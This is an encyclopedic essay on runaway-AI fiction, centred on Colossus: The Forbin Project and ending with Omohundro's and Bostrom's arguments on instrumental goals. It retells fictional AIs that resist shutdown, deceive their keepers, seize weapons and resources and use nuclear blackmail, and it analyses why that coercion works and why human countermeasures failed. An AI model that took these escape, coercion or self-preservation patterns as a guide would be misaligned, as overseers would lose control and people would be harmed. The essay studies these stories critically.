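# Runaway AI in fiction: how stories show machines escaping control and gaining resources, and what the stories do to expectations

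## What a runaway-machine story is and where it came from

In a runaway-machine story, a computer or automated system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. Novelists, film-makers and game designers have used the plot steadily since the 1960s. A well-known early example is *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 American film in which a US and a Soviet defence computer link up and rule humanity by threatening nuclear attack. Researchers, journalists and politicians now refer to such stories when they discuss real artificial intelligence (AI), and companies train AI language models on text that includes the stories.

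Both halves of the definition matter, because a faulty machine that engineers can switch off is only an accident, and when an unstoppable machine does exactly what its owners want, the danger is the owners. Neither half requires consciousness or malice. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *AI* entry, most writers would call a machine an AI only if it is self-aware, and plenty of fictional computers do become self-aware. But a system can escape its operators' control without being conscious, and one of the earliest in the genre seems to do so.

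The runaway machine also differs from the robot revolt, though films often mix them. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) describes two somewhat contradictory pictures of the computer from the 1940s and 1950s: throngs of individual robots, each with a brain the size of a skull, and a single immense installation of panels, switches and vacuum tubes. Robots threaten people physically, and people can at least try to fight them. The single installation needs no robots to be dangerous, because it runs, or comes to run, things like missiles, power stations, telephones and the food supply. Attacking it is not much use when people depend on it to eat. Even Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films and a byword for killer robots, starts with infrastructure. In the plot as Deseret News (2026) retells it, Skynet's first hostile act is to send unmanned bombers against Russia, which it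 can do because the United States has put it in charge of strategic defence.

### The line before 1966

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a country have destroyed most of their machines because a scholar persuaded them that machines evolve far faster than animals and would come to dominate humans, who would become their attendants. Butler recalled in a preface to the novel that the first part he wrote was "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper article he published in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1863 under the name "Cellarius". Butler contributed the idea of growth without a planner, in which machines as a whole improve until people cannot do without them, though no single machine rebels.

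In E. M. Forster's novella *The Machine Stops*, people live underground in separate cells, where one system, the Machine, feeds them and carries their conversations. The novella came out in November 1909, and the BBC filmed it in 1966, according to *When the Machine Stops*, an IAI essay on its reputation. The Machine does not rebel, but Kuno, a young man who has climbed to the surface without permission, complains to his mother about its direction: "The Machine proceeds – but not to our goal." Its Mending Apparatus had closed the gap he left in a tunnel, then sent out long white worms to drag him home, along with the brushwood, ferns and everything else they could move. This reads more like maintenance than punishment. Forster had described what AI researchers now call misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want.

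Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) supplied the word "robot" and the rival plot, in which manufactured workers become conscious and overthrow the people who made them. Franklin calls these robots organic androids; they are not computers, or even mechanical. Čapek gave them a grievance, which Butler's and Forster's machines lack.

American pulp magazines then overused the theme. Their artificial brains tended to go mad and turn on their creators, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an atom-powered metal brain builds an army of robots 300 feet tall. By 1946 the plot was familiar enough for Murray Leinster to joke about it in "A Logic Named Joe". The story is about a networked home computer that becomes independent and enterprising, and the narrator assures the reader that Joe is not "one of these ambitious robots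 you read about".

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the most carefully argued and least violent of these early stories. Four giant computers called the Machines each plan the economy of one region of the world. They are bound by Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot, in order of priority, to avoid harming humans or letting them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself. Then small problems appear. A canal in Mexico runs two months late, a Spanish mercury mine loses output, and an iodine plant fails. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, looks for the cause. His experts tell him that the Machines cannot malfunction and that it would be hard to feed them false data, since they reject any figure that conflicts with the rest of their data. The remaining explanation is that people are disobeying the Machines. Byerley suspects the Society for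 Humanity, a group of powerful men who want the Machines gone, of ignoring instructions to discredit them.

Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, replies that disobedience cannot explain it either. Each time an executive departs from an instruction, the Machine allows for that in the next one, so an executive who disobeys again ends up doing what the Machine wanted. Calvin thinks nothing has gone wrong. The Machines have widened the First Law from individual humans to humanity as a whole. Economic disorder would harm humanity most, and losing the Machines would cause the worst disorder, so the Machines must preserve themselves first. They are therefore easing the Society's members out of positions of influence, while hurting each as little as possible. AI researchers would call survival here an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps with almost any final goal.

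Calvin admits that this is a guess. When Byerley put the problem to the Machine, it answered only that the matter admitted of no explanation. Deseret News retells Calvin's theory more or less as fact, but Asimov never confirms it. That seems important because a Machine steering humanity would look the same from the outside as one making small mistakes. Calvin finds the prospect wonderful, while Byerley finds it horrible. Asimov probably sided with Calvin, since The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes him as consistently favourable to a machine-run society. The story added to the genre a takeover carried out through economic planning, without threats.

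In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), a story of less than a page, engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets through one switch and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." One engineer leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses it shut. The story is one of the genre's clearest examples of a control handover, the point at which people give a machine authority that they cannot take back. The engineers hand over control when they throw the switch, but they find out only a few seconds later. *The computer in science fiction* identifies Brown's story as probably the first version of a plot that can be told as a four-sentence joke, a two-hour film such as *Colossus*, or a novel.

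In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* published in the mid-1960s, the world's telephone network comes alive although nobody set out to build a mind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups it with Brown's "Answer" as a story of intelligence that emerges by itself once a data-processing system is complex enough. Brown's engineers know they are doing something momentous, but people installed Clarke's network for ordinary calls, and nobody ever decided to trust it. The premise was fairly close to the industry's own publicity, since the Bell System, the American telephone company, advertised the desk telephone as an input device to the largest information network in the world.

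### The real machines

Before the 1940s, writers mostly gave thinking machines a human shape. The first digital computers looked nothing like people, and writers changed their fictional machines accordingly. Around 1970 a powerful computer was still a mainframe, a machine that filled a room and served a whole institution. Few writers predicted that this would change. John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959) still has programs on packs of punched cards in 2044. A mainframe is convenient for a plot because it stands in a known place, behind a door, with a power supply, so the characters can confront it. But the author then has to explain why nobody turns it off, as Brown does with the lightning bolt.

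The biggest of the real machines were military. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the US Air Force's system for defending North America against Soviet bombers, and the first large-scale computerised command-and-control network. Radar stations sent digitised readings over telephone lines to a direction centre, where an IBM computer, the AN/FSQ-7, merged them into a single picture of the sky. Operators watched this picture on consoles and used it to guide interceptors towards their targets. The AN/FSQ-7 was the largest computer ever built from separate components. A direction centre was a hardened four-storey blockhouse with 3.5 acres of floor space and generators in a building next door. The first opened in 1958, and SAGE stayed in service into the 1980s.

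In 1958 the Air Force also planned to buy 13 transistor-based successors, partly for use in nuclear bunkers. It cancelled the plan, but an underground centre completed in Canada in 1963 received one of the old vacuum-tube machines instead. So a bunker held an air-defence computer fed by distant radars three years before D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, the 1966 novel on which the film is based.

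The "semi" in SAGE's name refers to the people at consoles who took part in every interception. American nuclear weapons likewise required an order from the president. People feared that this would have to change, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and leaves little time for deliberation. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has already made its retaliation automatic. American bombers attack, damaged equipment makes it impossible to recall one of them, and the attack sets off a Soviet doomsday weapon. The characters lose control to an automatic trigger, although the film has no thinking machine.

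Franklin writes that malfunctions and human errors at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, almost caused nuclear war many times. That probably overstates the danger in the best-known cases. A training program produced false warnings of a Soviet missile attack in November 1979, and a faulty chip did the same in June 1980. Officers checked the warnings against other sensors and concluded that no attack was under way. Unlike the characters in a runaway-machine story, people still had the authority to disregard the computers.

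The remaining element was a link between computers. In October 1969 researchers in California sent the first message over the ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon's research agency funded so that distant institutions could share their machines. It connected four sites by the end of that year. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* premiered in April 1970. The ARPANET cannot have given Jones the idea, since his novel is three years older, and SAGE had already been sending data over telephone lines for a decade. But by the time the film opened, engineers had made two computers in different cities exchange messages.

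### The order of the plot

The computers of 1970 had few ways to act on the world except through the people and equipment around them. People now often compare these stories with real AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as email, code or a web browser. Asimov's Machines are not agents in this sense, because they only issue instructions, and Byerley points out that they have no way to enforce them. Calvin's answer also applies to systems outside the story, which may not need tools of their own if nearly everyone follows their advice and they can predict who will not.

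What a machine gains on the way to power also needs a name. Resource acquisition covers its gaining of computing power, money, energy, weapons, factories or human helpers. A self-expanding machine goes further and enlarges, copies or rebuilds itself without new human decisions, a possibility that the mathematician John von Neumann studied formally in the 1940s. With those terms in place, the common plot runs roughly in this order:

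1. People give a machine authority over something vital, usually for a respectable reason such as speed or safety.
2. The machine disobeys, whether from a fault, a conflict between its instructions, or an interpretation of its task that nobody intended.
3. When people try to stop it, it coerces them, by threatening harm or by withholding something they need.
4. It acquires resources beyond those it started with.
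5. It grows, by adding to itself or by building a successor.
6. The story ends with the machine's defeat, with human submission, or with the question still open.

The early stories rarely contain all six. Butler writes almost entirely about growth. Brown gets from authority to the ending in a few seconds. Asimov's Machines barely need to acquire resources, because they begin with the whole world economy, and their coercion is mild, since most of its victims find other jobs. The control handover can also come at different points in the order. In "Answer" it comes at the first step, but in a story where people could still cut the power after the first disobedience, it comes later, when the machine finds a threat that works.

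Endings vary more than the genre's reputation suggests. Stories in which humans revolt against a more or less benign mechanical ruler were common well before *Colossus*, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) as one. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), the benevolent intelligence that has been providing for humanity says goodbye and leaves by choice, so that people will not stagnate in its care.

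## The linked computers of Colossus: The Forbin Project

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* goes through all six steps in 100 minutes, roughly in order. The film, written by James Bridges and directed by Joseph Sargent, adapts *Colossus* (1966), the first novel by D. F. Jones, a British writer who was a naval commander in the Second World War, according to the publisher Hachette Australia. The computer cannot move, and for much of the story it cannot speak. People give it or build for it nearly everything it gains.

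### From the handover to Crete

The film opens with Dr Charles Forbin alone inside Colossus, a computer he designed that fills caverns under the Rocky Mountains. He starts it up, walks out and seals the doors behind him. Colossus has its own nuclear reactor, and a moat of lethal radiation surrounds it. The designers meant to protect it from Soviet bombs and saboteurs, but as a result nobody, including them, can go back in or cut its power.

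The President tells the world that since 3 a.m. a machine has been responsible for defending the United States and its allies. *Overview* (2019), a retelling on the film-design website Sci-fi interfaces, gives the speech at length. Colossus will study intelligence, decide whether an attack is coming and, if so, launch the weapons itself. The President recommends it because he says it knows no fear, hate or envy, and he adds, "It cannot act at all so long as there is no threat." The handover of control is unusually deliberate. Colossus receives, without asking, the American nuclear arsenal and more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices, which monitor radio, television and satellite traffic. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a longer analysis on the same website, points out that Colossus can launch missiles but cannot aim them, a limit that matters later in the story.

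Within minutes of its activation, Colossus's display boards show the message "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM." The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, which the CIA had failed to identify. Forbin remarks only that Colossus may be built better than he thought, treating the first sign that the machine exceeds its design as good news.

Colossus requests a connection to Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, and both governments agree, the President partly because he hopes to learn what Guardian can do. The two computers start with the multiplication table and reach calculus in less than an hour. Within a few hours, their printouts contain a new statement about gravitation. They then switch to a language of their own that no scientist on either side can read. Colossus has gained an ally and a private channel, and it needed only each government's curiosity about the other's machine to get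 them.

The leaders now worry that the computers are trading military secrets, so they cut the line. Colossus looks for other routes through the communications network, demands the link back, and warns that "ACTION WILL BE TAKEN". According to Jovial Jay's RetroZap retrospective, *Colossus*, the scientists think this is a bluff. Colossus launches a missile at an oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian launches one at Texas. The Americans restore their end of the line, and Colossus shoots down the missile bound for Texas. The Soviets restore theirs too late, and the other missile destroys the complex and the town beside it.

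From here on, the machines use nuclear blackmail to get what they want. Both governments help them by lying about what happened. The Americans blame a stray test missile and the Soviets blame a meteorite, so hardly anyone outside the two leaderships knows there is anything to resist.

Forbin flies to Rome to talk privately with Dr Kuprin, who designed Guardian. Colossus demands to speak to Forbin, and his staff eventually admit where he has gone. The machines threaten Moscow, so Soviet agents shoot Kuprin before the two men can talk. Colossus explains that Kuprin was redundant because Forbin was available. It now has only one chief designer to watch, and it has learned that a government will kill its own leading scientist on demand.

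In California, Colossus puts Forbin under house arrest and supplies specifications for cameras, microphones and later a voice synthesiser, which his colleagues build and install. According to Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024), a blog that retells the film scene by scene, it also sets his timetable for meals, drinks and exercise. Forbin wins one concession by claiming that a colleague, Dr Cleo Markham, is his mistress and that he needs privacy with her. Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires, rejects "every night" as something he wants rather than needs, and accepts four. It turns off the bedroom camera on those nights as agreed, which gives the scientists a way to communicate unobserved.

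They use it for two plans. The quick one is to overload Colossus with a doctored version of a routine test program. Colossus notices immediately and orders guards to shoot the two programmers responsible, Fisher and Johnson, and to leave the bodies in Forbin's view for 24 hours. This gives Colossus a deterrent against individuals as well as governments, but only because soldiers are willing to fire on their own side.

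Forbin concludes that the missiles are the machine's only real power, so the slow plan is for American and Soviet maintenance crews to replace the warheads' triggers with dummies over three years. Colossus then seems to help by ordering both countries to re-aim their missiles at states it does not yet control, which gives the crews an excuse to open the missiles sooner. The conspirators celebrate, but Colossus has been watching the crews through cameras that humans installed in the silos on its instructions.

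Colossus responds in a worldwide broadcast, over television and radio networks that it has ordered people to connect. "This is the voice of world control. I bring you peace," it begins, then offers humanity a choice between plenty and "unburied death". While the world watches, it detonates two warheads in their silos, one in each country, killing the crews who were changing the triggers. The public learns in the same few minutes that Colossus rules them and that it kills people who resist.

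Finally, Colossus orders its own expansion. It has drawn up plans for a larger complex on Crete and leaves humans to decide where the island's 500,000 people will go. (*Overview* places this order just before the broadcast, the blog just after it.) Forbin must supervise the construction, because Colossus, like several later fictional computers that order their own hardware, still needs people to build it. Colossus tells Forbin that in time he will regard it with love. He replies, "Never," and the film ends.

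### Why the blackmail works

The film presents Colossus as smarter than any human, but its threat is crude. In *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), the AI researcher David Pynadath jokes that a machine with the same weapons could do as well with one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X."

A government threatened with a strike does better to give in when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to a strike if it refuses, *D* is the damage the strike would do, and *C* is the harm from giving in. Colossus first demands a communications line, so *C* looks small, while *D* is at least the loss of a town. Only *p* is in doubt. The scientists put it near zero when they refuse, and close to one after two missile launches.

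Human leaders find it hard to get *p* that high. If one superpower threatened over the telephone to destroy a town, the other could reasonably doubt it, because the attacker would lose towns in return. Colossus has no towns to lose. It sits in a bunker that Forbin's team designed to survive a nuclear war, and retaliation would mostly kill people who had not ordered the strike. The Soviet Premier sees this and does not retaliate. The President has also vouched for the machine's lack of fear, which he saw as an advantage against the Soviet Union but which now makes its threats against him more believable. A threat to fire a single missile at an oil field is also more believable than a threat to launch everything, because Colossus needs people.

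The link with Guardian matters more than it first seems. If neither machine can re-aim its missiles, the American ones presumably still point at Soviet targets and the Soviet ones at American targets. Colossus alone could have threatened mainly Soviet targets, which Washington might have tolerated for a while. With Guardian as a partner, it can also threaten Texas. The film never states this, but it would explain why the machines treat the connection as worth a nuclear exchange.

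Blackmail also works only if obedience brings safety. Colossus is fairly reliable about this. It intercepts the missile once the Americans comply, and it leaves the bedroom camera off. The exception is the Soviet town. The longer Sci-fi interfaces analysis notes that the Soviets say they are trying to reconnect Guardian but cannot do it in time, so the machine punishes them for being slow. This is unjust, but it probably strengthens the blackmail, because it teaches both governments to comply before arguing.

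Each concession then makes the next demand harder to refuse. Reconnecting the line lets the two computers coordinate their arsenals. Installing cameras makes Colossus more likely to catch a saboteur, which raises *p* for every later act of resistance. Re-aiming the missiles extends the threat to countries that might have stayed outside it. Giving in to each demand also does less harm than the strike that would follow a refusal, so refusing never looks sensible to whoever has to decide that day. Together, the concessions end human self-government, but Colossus does not say so until the broadcast.

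The attempts at resistance fail partly because the humans are overconfident. Film Fanatic's *Colossus* criticizes them as smug for still assuming they can outsmart a computer they designed to be impenetrable. The overload is the clearest example, since it attacks Colossus through an input that Colossus reads. Disarming the missiles is a much better idea because it targets the threat itself, but it works only once nearly all of them are disarmed. The Sci-fi interfaces analysis puts the United States arsenal at 31,255 nuclear weapons at its peak, shortly before the film. Disabling 99 per cent of them would have left Colossus with more than 300. The crews would also have had to keep the secret for years from a machine with cameras in the silos. Pynadath's rule is too simple here, because a machine that followed it but had no surveillance would have kept issuing threats while the crews took its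 weapons apart.

Colossus's real weakness is that it depends on people to re-aim missiles, install cameras, shoot prisoners and clear Crete, but nobody exploits this. If enough of them had refused at once, Colossus could not have governed, though it could still have caused destruction. Mass refusal might also have failed, since the first people to refuse would probably have died and everyone else would have heard about it. But the two governments kept the crisis secret, so the public never had the chance to try.

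### The novel and its sequels

The handover is worse in Jones's novel than in the film, because Forbin has misgivings about it. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) recounts an exchange in which an equally worried colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, and Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everyone else. The President is so eager to give up the responsibility that he doesn't listen. Forbin also reacts differently in the novel when Colossus first shows independence by asking to communicate with Guardian. He is alarmed that the machine can ask at all.

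In the novel's missile exchange, both computers refuse to shoot down the missiles until the leaders give in. They then destroy both, but the explosions still kill thousands. Colossus punishes tampering with the warheads more harshly than in the film, using a Soviet missile to destroy Los Angeles. It chooses the Isle of Wight for its new complex, rather than Crete as in the film. Forbin, in anguish, asks the machine to kill him, and it tells him that he will come to love it. He answers "Never!", and the book ends with the word "Never?"

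*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) takes place five years later, and by then the question mark looks justified. Colossus has abolished war and poverty. A religious movement, the Sect, worships it, and Forbin has accepted its rule and works as its director of staff. Colossus also runs cruel experiments to learn about human emotion. In one that Dellinger describes, it puts the *Mona Lisa* in danger to see if an artist will die for it, and the artist does. Cleo Markham, now Forbin's wife, has joined a resistance group, and Forbin changes sides after Colossus imprisons her. The conspirators finally defeat the machine with a mathematical problem that Martians transmit to them by radio. The Martians had wanted Colossus out of the way, and as it breaks down, it tries to warn Forbin of a danger from space.

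In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians arrive and demand half the world's oxygen, which would kill about a quarter of its people. Forbin's colleague Blake breaks into the original Colossus in the Rockies and switches it back on. It regains control of enough nuclear weapons to bargain with, and after Forbin dies destroying the Martians' oxygen collector, it negotiates a slower, harmless rate of extraction. Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people can learn to guard themselves. Humans have ended the machine's rule with alien help, only to find that they need it back. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* entry rates the first novel the best of the three, and the later plots suggest that this is right, but they also show that Jones was less sure than Forbin that the answer should be "never".

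### Readings of the film

"The object in constructing me was to prevent war," Colossus tells the world, and adds that it has done so. Many critics accept this claim. *Report Card* (2019), also from Sci-fi interfaces, holds that Colossus does what the humans ask and that the problem is how it does it. Cynthia C. Scott, in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, summarizes the logic: humans make war, so a machine that must secure peace must control humans.

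On this reading, the film is about misalignment, and the computer has not malfunctioned. Even the President's reassurance that Colossus cannot act without a threat remains true if Colossus counts disconnection as a threat. The longer Sci-fi interfaces analysis describes how the machine improves its reasoning and hardware, extends its control over people, and seizes weapons. These are all instrumental goals. According to Frame Rated's *Colossus*, the director, Sargent, wanted viewers to begin by fearing that the machines would take over and end by fearing that they would not.

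It is hard to agree with him fully. Colossus defends its killings by claiming that thousands of deaths now will prevent millions later, which depends on its forecast being right. The film offers little evidence for the forecast beyond some fast mathematics and a few physics results that Forbin admires. The Sci-fi interfaces analysis, which takes the machine's case seriously, also points out that people did move back from nuclear war through statesmanship, without a dictator.

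The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* entry finds a different message, which it calls the usual one: it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy to machines. The two readings are compatible up to a point, but they would lead to different judgments if Colossus ended war and disease and never had to kill anyone again. Someone who objected only to its methods would then have little left to object to, while someone who cares about autonomy would object as much as before. Colossus addresses this second critic when it argues that submitting to a machine hurts human pride less than submitting to other humans.

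Other critics think the premise is too silly to support either message. *Colossus*, an essay on the University of Southern California's Scalar platform, finds the film's warning too obvious and implausible to have much force, because audiences must accept that both superpowers gave computers irrevocable control of their missiles. It also calls the President bizarrely complacent. *Colossus (1970)* (2022), on a University of Sydney blog, jokes that the contractor switched the machine on without beta testing. By contrast, Kulon's magazine retrospective, also titled *Colossus*, counts Jones's novel among the more realistic stories of an AI takeover.

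Pynadath has a good answer to the complaint that Colossus has no off switch. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), was built for a space programme, and an astronaut can shut down its higher functions. Colossus was built for a military programme that feared Soviet interference, and any switch that Americans could reach would have been a target. That makes the sealed bunker believable, but it does not explain why nobody first ran Colossus for a year without live missiles. This objection is weaker against the novel, where at least the chief designer has doubts before Colossus is switched on.

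### Production, reception and rediscovery

The Control Data Corporation, an American computer maker, lent the production $4.8 million worth of equipment, more than twice the film's budget of about $2 million. In return, its name appeared prominently on every machine. The computers worked, so the studio had to control the sound stage's temperature and humidity, and it banned technicians from drinking coffee near them. Sargent filmed on two large sets at once, the control centre and the White House, so that the actors could talk over one another through the video links. Working titles included *The Day the World Changed Hands*, according to *The Forbin Project*, a catalogue entry from the film channel Turner Classic Movies.

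Universal opened the film as *The Forbin Project* in a single New York cinema, with no publicity, and it took 7,473 dollars in its first week. The studio withdrew it and brought it back in August 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. An October run on 37 New York screens earned a disappointing 150,000 dollars, and the film took 308,828 dollars in total at the cinemas tracked by the trade paper *Variety*. It was nominated for a Hugo, the main science-fiction award, but did not win. Frame Rated wrongly says that it won and calls it a slow-burning success, which these figures do not seem to support.

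*Colossus*, a review on the science-fiction film site Moria, attributes the film's small audience to poor distribution. The film also had no major stars. Reviews were mostly favourable. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* liked its humour and intelligence, but Tom Milne of *Time Out*, in a review excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, thought the "craven script" became timid after an excellent beginning. The film later gained a cult following.

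Universal and Imagine Entertainment planned a remake with Ron Howard as director. Will Smith agreed to star in October 2010, and by 2013 the project was on its third screenwriter, but it then lapsed. The failed remake gave entertainment websites a reason to write about the original in June 2026. *You Probably Haven't Seen This 1970s Sci-Fi Masterpiece* (Gunning, 2026) appeared on 9 June, *Niedocenione arcydzieło science fiction sprzed 56 lat* (Krajewski, 2026) on a Polish site on 10 June, and *Ce thriller SF oublié sur l'IA a failli revenir avec Will Smith* (Fromentin, 2026) on a French site on 11 June. All three have the same Will Smith angle, so the later two were probably based on the first, and the articles are weak evidence that people in three countries had rediscovered the film independently.

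The interest lasted into the autumn. In October the personal blog Thanks for that, Jim suggested that the film might turn out to be the most prophetic ever made. Keith Roysdon's CrimeReads essay, *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), followed on 2 December. Roysdon had just rewatched the film for the first time in decades, and begins with a few-second shot of a boy in a white T-shirt with the Colossus logo. The boy is in the crowd waiting for Colossus to announce its plans for mankind. Roysdon points out that somebody must be making the shirts and that they are selling. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek had mentioned the same boy two years earlier and raised the question of whether he bought the shirt before the machine became a dictator or wore it out of gratitude for the end of the Cold War.

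Roysdon connects the shirt with the public's embrace of AI in 2026, and the film with a warning that Jacob Coxon posted in September after resigning from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, both private companies, of racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. In the film, by contrast, two governments hand their missiles to finished machines. Coxon's warning is probably closest to the film's events on Crete, where Colossus sets out to build something more powerful than itself.

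## How and why fictional machines stop obeying

Colossus escapes control because its designers sealed it inside a mountain and gave it command of the missiles, and it turns on them because they told it to prevent war. A machine with the same missiles could have a different motive. How a machine escapes mostly determines whether people can stop it, and its motive determines whether the story has to make it conscious or hateful.

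### Routes out of control

In *WarGames* (1983), which later influenced US policy on computer security, people give a computer authority in advance because they have stopped trusting each other. During a surprise drill, many of the Air Force officers who control nuclear missiles refuse to turn their launch keys, a kind of refusal that almost nobody makes in *Colossus*. Engineers at NORAD treat the refusals as a defect and give the launch controls to WOPR, a computer that runs simulated nuclear wars around the clock and learns from the results.

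In *WarGames*, David Lightman, a Seattle high school student looking for new computer games, unknowingly dials into a military computer called WOPR and chooses Global Thermonuclear War from its list. He plays the Soviet side. WOPR continues the game after the connection breaks, and because it does not distinguish a simulation from a war, it fills NORAD's screens with invented Soviet bombers and submarines. The commanders are about to retaliate when bases that were supposedly hit report that they are unharmed. WOPR then starts working out the launch codes to fire the real missiles itself. Nobody dares unplug it, because the computers in the missile silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that an enemy had destroyed WOPR, and would launch all the missiles.

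In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, briefly describes a defence computer that people "trusted to run it all". He says it became intelligent, saw everyone as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond", according to Shields's transcript on a fan site. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds an attempted shutdown. When the computer, Skynet, becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. The *Terminator* encyclopedia on Fandom also gives the shutdown attempt as the reason Skynet came to see humanity as a threat.

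The astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* can switch HAL 9000 off, but it still turns against them. The novel, which Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, traces this to conflicting orders. HAL has a general duty to report information accurately, and special orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from David Bowman and Frank Poole, the two astronauts who are awake. It cannot do both while they keep talking to it, but if they were dead, it would have nobody to lie to. The film explains hardly any of this. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, and the astronauts find nothing wrong. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole, then three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

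Clarke attributed HAL's behavior to bad instructions, but Stanley Kubrick, who directed the film and wrote it with him, attributed it to emotion. Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar* quotes Kubrick as saying that HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. He expected computers more intelligent than people to develop fear, love and envy, and thought that one could have a nervous breakdown.

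Other machines emerge from a network without anyone deciding to trust them. In Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", every telephone in the world rings at once, and by the time a group of engineers works out that the network has become conscious, it is too late to cut the links. *Terminator 3* (2003) changes Skynet into software that has spread through ordinary computers, so the heroes who set out to destroy its core find that it has none. Skynet also deceives the military, which gives it control of military systems to fight a computer virus that is actually Skynet itself.

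In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot named Ava escapes by deception. She has no weapons, no network connection and no authority over anything. Nathan, who runs a search-engine company, keeps her locked in his remote house and invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week judging whether she is conscious. Ava causes power cuts that disable the cameras, and uses them to tell Caleb not to trust Nathan. She also seems to be falling in love with Caleb. After learning that Nathan scraps his old models, Caleb secretly changes the locks so that the doors will open at the next power cut. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to get out. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and she escapes in the helicopter meant for Caleb, leaving him trapped in the house. Nathan's locks are good, but he had picked Caleb partly for his loneliness, which made Caleb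 easier for Ava to manipulate.

### What the machines want

WOPR pursues its assigned goal literally, trying to win nuclear wars without distinguishing real ones from simulations. Colossus pursues the goal of preventing war in much the same way, but its story is also partly one of benevolent rule, in which a machine takes charge of people for their own good. Asimov's Machines do this gently. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to serve people and guard them from harm forbid anything risky, including most hobbies, and operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy.

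Skynet in *Terminator 2* acts to preserve itself, as do HARLIE and P-1, computers in two 1970s novels. Self-preservation also drives at least part of what HAL does. Hatred is a rarer motive than the genre's reputation suggests. The purest case is AM, in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a war computer that becomes conscious, absorbs its rivals and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for 109 years. It hates humans for giving it a mind that it can use only for war.

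Sudden consciousness explains why a machine begins to act for itself, but not what it will do. Writers usually add a motive, such as Skynet's fear or AM's resentment.

| Work | Route out of control | Main motive | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Authority granted in advance | Benevolent rule | The Machines go on ruling |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Authority granted in advance, then awakening | Hatred | Permanent rule |
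| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Conflicting orders | Self-preservation, or the mission | Off switch |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | Authority granted in advance | Assigned goal, then benevolent rule | Permanent rule |
| *WarGames* | Authority granted in advance | Assigned goal | Learned futility |
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | Authority granted in advance, then awakening | Self-preservation | A long war |
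| *Ex Machina* | Deception of a keeper | Escape | The machine gets away |

### The argument from instrumental goals

A machine might resist its operators without becoming conscious or hating anyone. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, argued that even a machine with harmless goals could do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources "unless explicitly counteracted".

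*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) uses the example of a robot built to play chess. If the robot chooses whatever actions best serve that goal, it will avoid being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will protect the goal from tampering, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. It will also try to get matter, energy and computing time, and has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in the process. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds that the robot could spend money on chess books and tutors, and could keep copies of itself in different places in case one is damaged. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls that a nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while members of some lecture audiences stood up red in the face to object.

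*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) put the argument in the form that philosophers now debate. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for these goals. People have no drive to fill in tax returns, for example, but they do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

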